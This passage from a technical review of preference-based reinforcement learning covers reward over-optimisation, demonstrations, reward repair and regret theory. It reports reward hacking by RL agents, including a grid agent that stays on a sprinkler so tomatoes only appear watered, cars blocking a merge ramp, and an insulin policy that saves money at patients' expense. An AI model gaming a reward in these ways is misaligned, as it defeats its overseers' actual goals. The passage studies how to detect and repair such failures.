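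Over-optimisation, where the learned reward rises without a matching rise in the teacher's own score, tended to shrink from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every design. Training the reward model on all the answers so far worked much better than using only the latest ones, which is consistent with the idea that a reward model must stay trained on earlier behaviour. But each round also added answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking about new behaviour from the effect of having more data.

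Where the policy restarts is relevant to the conflict between protecting one agent and learning a reusable reward. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting from the same base model every round was more reliable, though it limited how far the policy could be optimised. Each restart is somewhat like a retraining test, because a policy without the behaviour learned in earlier rounds has to learn from the current reward. The next questions are then about what that policy did. The test is less demanding than starting a robot from random movements, because the base model could already follow instructions.

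In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) similarly train a policy for control tasks on each corrected reward before they ask the next questions.

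## Combining earlier data with later questions

A query-driven run normally starts with a random policy and an untrained reward model, so the teacher's first answers provide information that a designer could have supplied without any queries, such as that a robot arm should move towards the object. Some query-driven methods instead start from query-free information, such as demonstrations, recordings of bad behaviour or a hand-written reward, and ask the teacher only about what that information leaves out or gets wrong.

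### Demonstrations and comparisons on Atari

Ibarz and colleagues, whose frozen rewards failed on three Atari games, trained their original agents on both demonstrations and comparisons. An agent that explores at random may never reach anything worth comparing, whereas a demonstration leads it directly to the interesting parts of the game. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time.

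An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent first trains on these recordings alone, with a loss that pushes the value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. The teacher then compares 500 pairs of clips from the resulting agent, and the reward model trains on the answers. After the agent trains on the recordings again, the usual loop begins, in which the agent acts, the teacher compares new clips, and the reward model trains on the new answers. The recordings stay in the replay buffer throughout, so the agent keeps imitating the expert to some degree.

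In one variant, the program also uses the demonstrations to create labels without further human input. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 questions with a random demonstration clip and marks the demonstration clip as better.

The researchers tried budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 scripted answers, with three runs of each design. The table gives approximate average scores for the full budget. The last column is for the same algorithm trained on demonstrations and the true reward.

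| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
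| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents that learned from demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation on every game except Private Eye. On six games they did so in every condition, even with the smallest budget.

Demonstrations made the biggest difference on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. Without them, extra answers didn't help on Hero. On Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 answers outscored one with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. At the researchers' rate of 750 answers per hour, the first agent took 2.9 hours of human time (1.5 for the answers and about 1.4 for the expert's play), and the second took 9.1. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed for a given score. Even a fifth of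 the demonstrations, usually a single episode, improved performance significantly.

On Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse because the expert played fairly poorly and the agent kept imitating it. Phasing out the imitation loss during training raised the Enduro score but lowered the scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The right amount of imitation therefore depends on how good the demonstrator is compared with what the agent could achieve, which a designer may not know in advance.

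Automatic labels helped on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. On Private Eye, ordinary comparisons left the agent worse than the pure imitator, and automatic labels recovered most of the loss. This is probably because the scripted teacher rates most pairs from that game as ties, whereas an automatic label always marks one of the pair as better. Automatic labels hurt performance on Breakout. The best way to score there is to send the ball through a gap so that it bounces around behind the wall, but the expert never did this, and the labels trained the reward model to favour the expert's weaker style. On most of the other games, automatic labels made no significant difference.

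The expert still outscored the agents on six of the nine games, often by a wide margin. The reward model isn't the only cause, since agents trained with the true reward also fell far short of the expert on most of those games. The approach is also fragile. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score in both the recordings and live play, and a small mismatch in how they did so cut the agent's score to zero on the games where it relies most on demonstrations.

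### Learning from bad behaviour

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, pre-train the reward model on bad behaviour, which is easier to produce than good demonstrations, which take skill. Their method, SDP, runs a random policy for 50,000 steps and labels every step with the lowest reward the task can give, which was zero in their tasks. It then trains the reward model to predict those labels.

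The same steps go into the replay buffer, and the agent trains on them briefly while gathering new experience. This changes its behaviour before the first question, so the teacher doesn't have to judge flailing that the reward model already scores low. Any query-driven method can then continue the training, replacing the zero rewards in the buffer as its reward model improves.

Random movement sometimes earns a little reward, so SDP's zero labels are not exact, but the error was small on the walking tasks. When Muslimani and Taylor instead used recordings of a fully trained Cheetah, SDP failed because it had trained the reward model to assign zero reward to good running. A random policy would be an equally poor source of labels for a task that starts close to success, such as keeping an upright pole balanced for a few seconds.

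They added SDP to PEBBLE, RUNE, SURF and MRN on nine tasks, with five runs of each. The versions without SDP received the same answers and the same random recordings, so any gain came from how SDP used them. These are the final results for PEBBLE with a scripted teacher. The first four rows are returns and the rest are success rates in percent.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
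| Cartpole, swing up | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Walker, walk | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah, run | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Quadruped, walk | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Window Open | 200 | 34 | 54 |
| Door Lock | 500 | 38 | 80 |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 42 | 80 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 4 | 36 |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10 | 66 |

The differences on Cheetah, Window Open and Door Unlock could be due to chance. Across all four methods, SDP significantly improved the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of 36 experiments and never made either significantly worse. That count is a little high, because a significant improvement on either measure was enough and the p-values appear to come from one-sided tests. The average also fell in a few cases, for example from 62% to 40% for RUNE on Door Lock.

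The experiments measure what SDP adds at a fixed budget, not how many more answers PEBBLE would need to match it, so the saving can't be expressed as a single ratio. The nearest evidence comes from a version in which the teacher gives each clip a numerical score, although an exact score is not equivalent to a preference query. With as few as 60 scores, an agent using SDP came close to one trained on the true reward. On Walker, adding SDP also improved performance at budgets of 60, 100 and 200 scores.

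Two control experiments suggest that the reward model learns what failure looks like in the particular task. Training it to output zero for made-up inputs or starting with all its weights at zero worked worse than training it on real steps. Recordings from a related task worked about as well as recordings from the task itself. For instance, recordings of a half-trained agent learning to stand helped another agent learn to walk.

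SDP also worked with human feedback. Sixteen participants gave 40 or 48 answers per run on two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on both tasks, in either final score or learning speed.

### Correcting a rough reward

A designer can often write a starting reward that captures part of the goal, and the residual reward models of Cao and colleagues add a learned correction to it. Keeping the starting reward fixed is important. On Button Press, they learned a starting reward from demonstrations, and success stalled at 20% when they fine-tuned the same network on comparisons. When they kept that reward fixed and learned a separate correction, success reached 100%.

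The correction is also necessary. Agents trained only on the starting rewards succeeded at most 60% of the time in tests on two tasks.

The reduction in feedback is clearer here than with SDP. PEBBLE's usual schedule for robot-arm tasks has 50 questions every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 questions over a run of 500,000 steps. When Cao and colleagues cut each session to five questions, for a total of 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. With a hand-written or language-model starting reward, it stayed at 85% or above. Starting rewards learned from demonstrations worked less well with small sessions, probably because the demonstrations covered few situations.

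A reasonable starting reward also reduces the harm from a teacher's wrong answers. On Button Press with 10% of answers wrong, MRN succeeded 16% of the time on its own and 99% with a hand-written starting reward. With 15% wrong, the success rates fell to 2% and 46%.

In one test, the researchers reversed the sign of the starting reward so that it favoured moving away from the goal, but the agent still reached 100% success. The correction network receives the starting reward as one of its inputs, so it can learn that the teacher prefers clips with low starting rewards. However, the method scales the starting reward to a standard deviation of 1 and keeps the correction between −1 and 1, so the correction can't reverse the order of two steps whose starting rewards differ by more than two standard deviations.

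Five human volunteers gave 400 answers on Window Open, and the agent learned faster than with PEBBLE. However, the interface showed the total reward above each clip as a guide, so the volunteers weren't relying only on their own judgement.

The researchers also trained policies in simulation with scripted answers and ran them on a real robot arm. After 600,000 training steps, the arm picked up a block and moved it to a target in 85% of attempts, while policies trained with PEBBLE never succeeded. On a pushing task, the success rate after 600,000 steps was 70%, compared with 50% for PEBBLE, but the gap narrowed after 800,000 steps, when the rates were 95% and 90%.

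### Repairing a reward that invites hacking

All the hand-written rewards in those robot tasks, even the reversed one, contain useful information about the goal. A reward that can be hacked is harder to correct, because the agent gets good at the wrong behaviour and then produces clips that show little else. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed Preference-Based Reward Repair for this situation. They argue that hacking mostly happens because the hand-written reward overvalues some behaviour, and that lowering the reward in a few places may therefore be enough.

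Like a residual reward model, the method adds a learned correction $g$ to the hand-written reward $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$. It also needs a reference policy, which can be an existing controller, a set of rules or an imitation of recorded behaviour. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy with PPO on the current reward. In the first round, the correction is zero.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy the same number of times.
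3. Ask the teacher to compare every run of the trained policy with every run of the reference policy.
4. Refit the correction to all the answers so far.

The correction minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat r_{\text{proxy}}+g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^-} g(\tau_{\text{win}})^2.$$

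$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run. The set $\mathcal{D}^+$ contains the pairs that the original reward ranks as the teacher does, and the penalty on them discourages unnecessary corrections. The set $\mathcal{D}^-$ contains the pairs that the original reward ranks wrongly. For these pairs, the loss penalises any change to the reward of the run that the teacher preferred, $\tau_{\text{win}}$, which favours lowering the reward of the other run instead. Both penalties weaken as answers accumulate, so the correction can raise rewards if the evidence supports this.

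The direction of the correction matters, as one of the test tasks shows. An agent in a small grid should water all the tomatoes, but it can also step on a sprinkler square that makes them look watered. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 50 to a run spent at the sprinkler and 5 to a reference run that waters a few tomatoes. The teacher prefers the reference run, so the correction has to close a gap of 45. Raising the reference run's reward by more than 45 would match the teacher's preference, but it would also make those few tomatoes so attractive that the agent would ignore the rest. This happened when the researchers used the cross-entropy loss alone. Lowering the reward for the sprinkler instead leaves the other tomatoes as attractive as before.

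A single answer from the teacher can be enough for the agent to find the best option. Suppose a hand-written reward gives options A, B, C and D the values 10, 8, 5 and 2, while their true values are 0, 9, 4 and 3, and the reference policy always picks C. The agent first picks A, and the teacher prefers C. The correction lowers A below C, so the agent moves on to B, the best option. Now suppose that D is really worth 12. The agent still settles on B, and the teacher prefers B to C. The hand-written reward already ranks them that way, so the agent has no reason to try D. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example. The method can stop improving once it beats the reference policy, particularly if the hand-written reward undervalues the best behaviour.

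### Four tasks with faulty rewards

The researchers tested the method on four tasks from Pan and colleagues' work on reward misspecification, including the motorway merge. A scripted teacher answered with Bradley-Terry probabilities.

| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | Resulting behaviour | Reference policy | Answers per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | sprinkler makes tomatoes look watered | agent stays at the sprinkler | trained on a grid with fewer tomatoes | 361 |
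| Traffic | rewards average speed, not short commutes | cars block the ramp | imitates a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Glucose | puts the cost of treatment first | insulin policy saves money at the expense of health | imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | strict lockdown even when infections are low | imitates real government policies | 6,241 |

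The researchers compared repair with several alternatives. One gathered no further data and trained on the hand-written reward with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. They used the true reward to choose the form of this penalty, so the baseline did as well as it could. Another learned a reward from scratch in the style of the 2017 method, with some reference runs among the clips. They also tested residual reward modelling, using PPO in place of SAC. All the query-driven methods received the same number of answers per round.

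| Method | Starts from the hand-written reward | Answers after two rounds (grid and traffic / glucose / pandemic) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving the reference policy | yes | none | worse than repair |
| Reward from scratch | no | 722 / 3,042 / 12,482 | level with repair on traffic, well behind on the others |
| Residual reward model | yes | 722 / 3,042 / 12,482 | well behind repair |
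| Repair | yes | 722 / 3,042 / 12,482 | best, or level with the best, on all four |

On a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and PPO trained on the true reward scores 1, repair finished above 0 on every task and close to 1 on the tomato grid. The first experiments used three runs, and the researchers later added six. With all nine, repair was significantly better than every question-asking alternative in at least one round on each task except traffic. No alternative was significantly better than repair once the questions had begun. Some caught up when they had more answers, but their scores fluctuated between rounds, and a user without the true reward couldn't tell which rounds were good.

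The tomato grid is simple enough to show why the other methods struggled. After 1,800 answers, the reward model learned from scratch gave a high reward for any visit to a tomato square, because the teacher had always preferred runs with more visits. The agent then stayed on one tomato forever, although only the first visit waters it. The agent trained with the residual reward model headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way, so the teacher could only compare trips along that path. The teacher's answers kept raising the learned reward for the path, and the agent never explored the top half of the grid.

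This is consistent with the good results of Cao and colleagues. In their tasks, an agent that follows the starting reward makes real progress, so clips of its own behaviour are worth comparing. When the starting reward leads to hacking, the teacher needs to compare that behaviour with something else, such as the reference policy's behaviour. With the three-term loss, the residual model matched the efficiency of repair only on traffic, so the contrast with the reference policy seems to matter as much as the loss.

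The reference policy doesn't have to be good. A randomly initialised one worked nearly as well, presumably because even aimless behaviour is better than reward hacking. The hand-written reward does have to contain some information about the task. Repair failed on the tomato grid when a random neural network replaced that reward. Repair still worked when the reward was too low in places, although it then needed more answers on the tomato grid.

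### Retraining and the glucose task

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested retraining on the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks. New policies trained on the repaired rewards scored close to PPO with the true reward on all three. One reason may be that repair trains a fresh policy in every round, as in the restarts of Wolf and colleagues. However, each round on these three tasks starts from a copy of the reference policy, which makes learning easier than starting from random movements.

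The researchers then trained the new policies for longer than they had trained any policy during the repair. The score held steady on traffic, improved on pandemic, and eventually fell on glucose. The teacher had only judged policies after a fixed amount of training, and with more training the insulin policy apparently learned behaviour that the repaired reward still scored too highly.

The researchers recommend training a new policy for as many steps as the policies in the repair rounds. That is sensible, but it means there is a limit to how hard anyone should optimise the repaired reward. The learned reward alone doesn't show where performance starts to decline. Another round of questions after longer training might fix the problem, but the researchers didn't test this.

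### What repair requires

Repair needs an informative hand-written reward and a second policy to compare against, while residual reward models need only the starting reward and PEBBLE needs neither. Repair also trains a complete policy between rounds of questions, so it uses a lot of computing time and in practice requires a simulator. The paper's regret bounds apply to a variant with extra exploration that these experiments didn't use.

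The questions are also more demanding. On three tasks, the teacher compares whole runs of 100 to 300 steps, and on the glucose task, it compares stretches of 1,920 steps. Most other methods use clips a second or two long. The researchers chose long runs because people, unlike a scripted teacher, don't seem to judge short clips by summed reward.

Finally, even the reduced number of answers is large. One round on the pandemic task takes 6,241 comparisons, or almost nine hours at five seconds each, and judging a whole lockdown policy would surely take longer than five seconds. Many of the answers are partly redundant because they all concern the same 158 runs, which a perfectly consistent teacher could rank with about 1,000 comparisons. Real teachers make mistakes, so some repetition is useful. When the researchers made the scripted teacher noisier, lowering its accuracy on a typical clear pair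 from 90% to 75%, repair did worse on the tomato grid.

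## What theory says about fixed and continuing feedback

Suppose the true reward for a robot is $x_1 - 2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the distance it travels in metres and $x_2$ is the number of vases it breaks. If the robot breaks no vases in the labelled segments, $x_2 = 0$ in all of them, and a learned reward of $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ predicts the teacher's answers exactly as well as the true reward does. More answers about segments in which no vases break would not reveal the difference.

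The agent now chooses between option A, $(5, 0)$, and option B, $(4, 4)$. The learned reward is 5 for A and 6 for B, so the agent picks B, even though the true reward is 5 for A and −4 for B.

One comparison of A with B would rule out this learned reward, because the teacher almost certainly prefers A, while any weight on $x_2$ above 0.25 ranks B higher. But a weight of 0.2 would still fit the teacher's answer, and with that weight the agent would prefer a third option, $(4.5, 4)$, whose true reward is −3.5. Ruling out that weight would take another question.

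Repeating the first question measures the weight poorly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the teacher picks A 99.99% of the time if the weight is −2 and 99.3% of the time if it is −1, so telling the two weights apart takes hundreds of answers. Comparing A with $(6, 1)$ works much better, because the probabilities of picking A are then 73% and 50%.

The agent can choose well without knowing the exact weight, because every weight below 0.25 makes it prefer A to B. Theorists therefore usually study regret, which is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the agent's policy.

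### Coverage and pessimism with fixed answers

The simplest results for query-free learning assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write it as $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists $d$ features and $\theta$ lists their weights. In the example, $\phi = (x_1, x_2)$ and the true weights are $\theta^* = (1, -2)$. A teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry model compares $n$ pairs. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two options in pair $i$. The matrix

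$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top$$

records how much the compared options differ in each feature. If they never differ in $x_2$, its entries for $x_2$ are zero.

The usual cross-entropy loss gives an estimate $\hat\theta$ that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, satisfies

$$\lVert\hat\theta - \theta^*\rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le c\,\beta_n, \qquad \beta_n = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n} + \lambda W^2}.$$

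Here $\lVert x\rVert_M$ means $\sqrt{x^\top M x}$, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible, $W$ is the largest allowed length of $\theta$, and $c$ is a constant that may differ between formulas. The factor $\kappa = 2 + e^{LW} + e^{-LW}$, where $L$ is the largest length of $\phi$, accounts for comparisons so one-sided that their answers carry little information. The left side weights each error by how much the comparisons tested it, so it can be small even when errors in untested features are large.

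Zhu and colleagues deal with the untested features through pessimism. Their algorithm keeps every $\theta$ that is close enough to $\hat\theta$ by this measure, scores each policy by the worst of these, and picks the policy with the best worst case. If $J$ is the true expected return, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\bar\phi(\pi^*)$ its average features, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le c\,\beta_n \,\lVert\bar\phi(\pi^*) - v\rVert_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

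The reference point $v$ is needed because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. A feature vector that is common in the data is a good choice. The last factor measures coverage, and it is small if the labelled pairs differ in the ways that separate the best policy from the reference.

Suppose each labelled pair differs by one metre in $x_1$ and not at all in $x_2$, and the reference is $(4, 0)$. The coverage factor is about 1 for A, but it would be $4/\sqrt\lambda$ if B were the best option. In that case the bound would never drop below $4cW$, however many answers the teacher gave, because $\beta_n$ is at least $\sqrt\lambda\, W$. If 1% of the pairs differed by one broken vase instead, the factor for B would be 40. The bound would then shrink as answers accumulated, but matching the bound for A would take 1,600 times as many answers.

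With pessimism, the data only has to cover the best policy, or whichever policy the learner has to match. If the learner considers weights on $x_2$ between −3 and 3 plausible, B's worst case is −8, so the learner correctly picks A. It would also pick A if people liked broken vases and the true weight were +2, and would then miss the benefit of B, which would be worth 12.

Without pessimism, even data that cover the best policy may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which choosing a policy directly from the fitted weights leaves an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any $n$ above 1, while the pessimistic learner's regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Fitting can go wrong when a bad action appears in hardly any comparisons and happens to win one. More answers about the other actions won't correct this. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons,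 the fitted weights got closer to the true ones by the measure above, but the policy chosen directly from them did not improve.

### General rewards and whole trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the linear reward with any class $\mathcal{G}$ of functions that contains the true reward $r^*$. Their algorithm keeps every function that explains the answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one, then chooses the policy with the best worst case relative to a reference. For two trajectories, let

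$$e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1) = \big[r^*(\tau^0) - r^*(\tau^1)\big] - \big[r(\tau^0) - r(\tau^1)\big]$$

be the error that a candidate $r$ makes about the difference between them. Coverage of a target policy $\pi$ is then

$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r\in\mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\pi,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[e_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_1}[e_r^2]}}\right\},$$

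where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the sources of the two trajectories in each labelled pair and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference behaviour. The top of the fraction is how much $r$ undervalues the target, and the bottom is how wrong $r$ is about the labelled pairs. In the vase example, a weight of −3 on $x_2$ fits every label but undervalues B by 4, so the coefficient for B is infinite.

With high probability, the regret relative to the target is at most

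$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2 \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ counts the meaningfully different preference predictions that the class can make and $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the preference curve. If the reference is the recorded behaviour itself, its coefficient is zero, so the learned policy should do at least as well as the recordings.

These bounds assume that the learner knows how the environment responds to actions. If it must also learn this from the recordings, Zhan and colleagues' bound has a second term that requires the recordings to cover the best policy's states and actions. Covering the features isn't enough. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, describes a case where the data cover all $d$ features, but learning from trajectories of $H$ steps still needs at least on the order of $(d/2)^H$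 samples. With ten features and ten steps, that is almost 10 million.

Zhan and colleagues also prove that trajectory comparisons can be uninformative even when every step of the best policy appears often in the data. Suppose each trajectory consists of two choices between $a$ and $b$, and the recordings contain only $ab$ and $ba$. The teacher finds them equally good. This fits a reward of 1 for each $a$ and also a reward of 1 for each $b$, so the learner can't tell whether $aa$ or $bb$ is best. Covering whole trajectories would solve the problem, but that is a much stronger requirement than covering each step. If the best policy chooses each action twice as often as the recordings do, it can produce a given 50-step trajectory $2^{50}$ times as often.

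*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from this result that learning from fixed comparisons is strictly harder than learning from recorded rewards. However, Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that covering single steps can be enough. Their regret bound for comparisons scales as $H^2\sqrt{C_{sa}/n}$, where $C_{sa}$ is the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often the recordings show it.

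The two results probably differ because of how the data were collected. Ren and Xie assume that one policy made all the recordings and chose each action from the current state alone. Such a policy would sometimes also produce $aa$ and $bb$, and comparing those two would resolve the ambiguity. Recordings from several operators, each with a fixed routine, could easily violate this assumption.

### Why a low test error isn't enough

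People usually check a reward model by measuring its error on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no fixed error above zero guarantees a good policy. If the data include every state and action, a low enough error does guarantee low regret, but the required error may be too small to reach.

The proof uses a bad policy whose states and actions make up 0.5% of the data, and a reward model that is exactly right everywhere else but gives the highest possible reward to everything this policy does. The model's average error is at most 0.5% of the reward's range, yet the bad policy is optimal under it. Adding data about this policy doesn't help with other bad policies. If an environment has 1,000 bad policies with no states and actions in common, at least one of them must make up 0.1% or less of any data set.

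Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures can still occur when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Their theorem doesn't contradict the guarantees for pessimistic methods, which score a policy under every plausible reward instead of using a single one.

The theorem shows that a harmful reward model with low error can exist, not that training is likely to find one. Tien and colleagues' robots failed despite accurate reward models, which is evidence that training sometimes does. Ordinary errors can also be enough to cause harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which a reward slightly confuses what people want with a means of getting it, and optimising that reward leads to very poor performance.

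### Exploring first, then asking

If coverage is the problem, an agent can explore before anyone answers a question. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) analyses a method in which the agent first explores without any reward, seeking out states and actions it has rarely tried. The algorithm then selects some of these for a teacher to label "good" or "bad". Finally, it computes a policy from the learned reward and the recorded experience.

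The algorithm chooses each question by considering all pairs of functions that nearly agree on the points chosen so far and picking the point where any such pair disagrees most. This calculation doesn't use the teacher's answers, so the algorithm can prepare the whole list of questions before the teacher starts. The method is therefore query-free, even though it chooses its questions carefully.

Up to logarithmic factors, it needs at most

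$$\frac{H D^2}{\Delta^2}$$

labels, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $D$ measures the complexity of the functions that might describe the teacher's answers. For linear and logistic functions, $D$ is roughly the number of features. The margin $\Delta$ measures the teacher's reliability, as each label is correct with probability above $\tfrac12 + \Delta$. A teacher who is always at least 80% reliable has a margin of 0.3. At 55%, the margin is 0.05 and the bound is 36 times as high.

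The bound doesn't depend on how close to optimal the policy has to be, because the true reward is always 0 or 1. Once the uncertainty at every explored point is smaller than the margin, rounding the estimate gives exactly the right reward there. With a finer-grained reward, the estimate would always have some error left to reduce.

In a small simulated environment, the method needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when questions were chosen at random. The method saves only the teacher's time. In an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the bound on the number of exploration episodes grows as $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed regret. With 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, getting within 1 point of the best policy could take 64 million episodes, ignoring constants. PEBBLE's exploration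 phase follows the same idea, but its 10,000 steps can't cover everything a simulated robot might do.

The result supports the narrower reading of Christiano and colleagues' experiment with early questions. In principle, questions asked before training can be enough if they cover what the final policy might do.

### Guarantees for continuing questions

An agent that keeps asking can collect whatever its data lack, so its guarantees don't need a coverage condition. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, study an agent that runs two policies, $\pi_t^1$ and $\pi_t^2$, in each round $t$ and has the teacher compare one trajectory from each. Its cumulative regret over $T$ rounds is

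$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi^*) - \frac{J(\pi_t^1)+J(\pi_t^2)}{2}\right].$$

After each answer, the algorithm refits the feature weights and keeps every policy that could still be the best. It then runs the two policies whose expected features differ most in ways that earlier comparisons haven't tested. In the vase example, B remains a candidate as long as a high enough weight on $x_2$ is plausible, so the agent tries it and the teacher's answer rules it out. The agent has to break four vases to learn this, which adds to its regret.

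The selection rule combines QPA's focus on behaviour relevant to the current policy with disagreement sampling's focus on uncertainty, two ideas that practical methods tend to separate. It would also avoid a problem in reward repair, where the agent may never try an option that the hand-written reward undervalues.

If the environment's dynamics are known, the agent's regret grows no faster than $\kappa d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many answers. If the agent has to learn the dynamics, the bound also depends on the number of states and actions.

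The algorithm requires a lot of computation because it has to search all possible policies in every round. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) replace this search by picking one plausible set of weights at random and training a policy on it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The teacher compares a trajectory from that policy with one from the previous policy. Sometimes the random weights overvalue an untested feature, which makes the agent try it. The regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$, provided that the reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives.

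The agent doesn't have to ask questions every round. In another version, it collects pairs of trajectories until the information in them, measured by the determinant of a matrix like $\Sigma$, has grown by a set factor. It then uses greedy experimental design to select the pairs that add the most information, and the teacher can label them all in one batch. The number of batches grows only as $d\log T$. With ten features, 10,000 rounds, a batch each time the determinant doubles, and the remaining constants equal to 1, there would be at most about 100 batches. Batching worsens the regret bound by only a constant factor.

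The number of answers may not fall as much. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a lower bound from 2023 showing that, in the worst case, keeping regret near $\sqrt T$ requires a number of answers proportional to $T$. In their Cartpole experiment, however, all versions performed about as well as PPO with the true reward, and the one with experimental design needed far fewer answers. Cartpole is an easy task, and a scripted teacher gave the answers.

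Earlier data can also reduce the regret from later questions. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a regret bound that becomes arbitrarily small with enough good recordings. One term in the bound accounts for the chance that the agent reaches a state and action that the recordings barely cover. This term is proportional to the number of later rounds divided by roughly the square root of the number of recordings, so a long run needs many recordings.

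### What the bounds have in common

For each main result, the table gives the number of answers sufficient for a regret of $\varepsilon$, omitting constants and logarithms. $\Lambda$ is the coverage factor in Zhu and colleagues' bound. The papers define $\kappa$ over different ranges, so the table can't show which method needs the fewest answers on a real task.

| Analysis | When the teacher answers | Sufficient answers | Main requirement |
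|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | before training | $\kappa^2 d\,\Lambda^2/\varepsilon^2$ | pairs cover the best policy |
| Zhan and colleagues | before training | $\kappa^2 C_r^2 \log\mathcal{N}/\varepsilon^2$ | pairs cover the best policy |
| Kong and Yang | after exploration, before the policy is computed | $HD^2/\Delta^2$ | thorough exploration, yes-or-no reward |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | every round | $\kappa^2 d^2/\varepsilon^2$, for average regret | search over all policies |
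| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | every round | $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | near-optimal policy for any reward |

Only the two analyses of fixed comparisons include a coverage term, which can be infinite. The results support continuing to ask questions as a way to get coverage when nobody knows in advance which behaviour will matter, but none of them proves that this works better than asking the same number of well-chosen questions earlier.

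The factor $\kappa$ makes most of these bounds looser than they need to be. If the rewards of two clips can differ by 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000, and some of the bounds contain its square. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) shows that, at least for single decisions, the dependence on $\kappa$ comes largely from the analysis. Using a finer measure of complexity, the paper finds that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards.

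### Do the results apply to deep networks?

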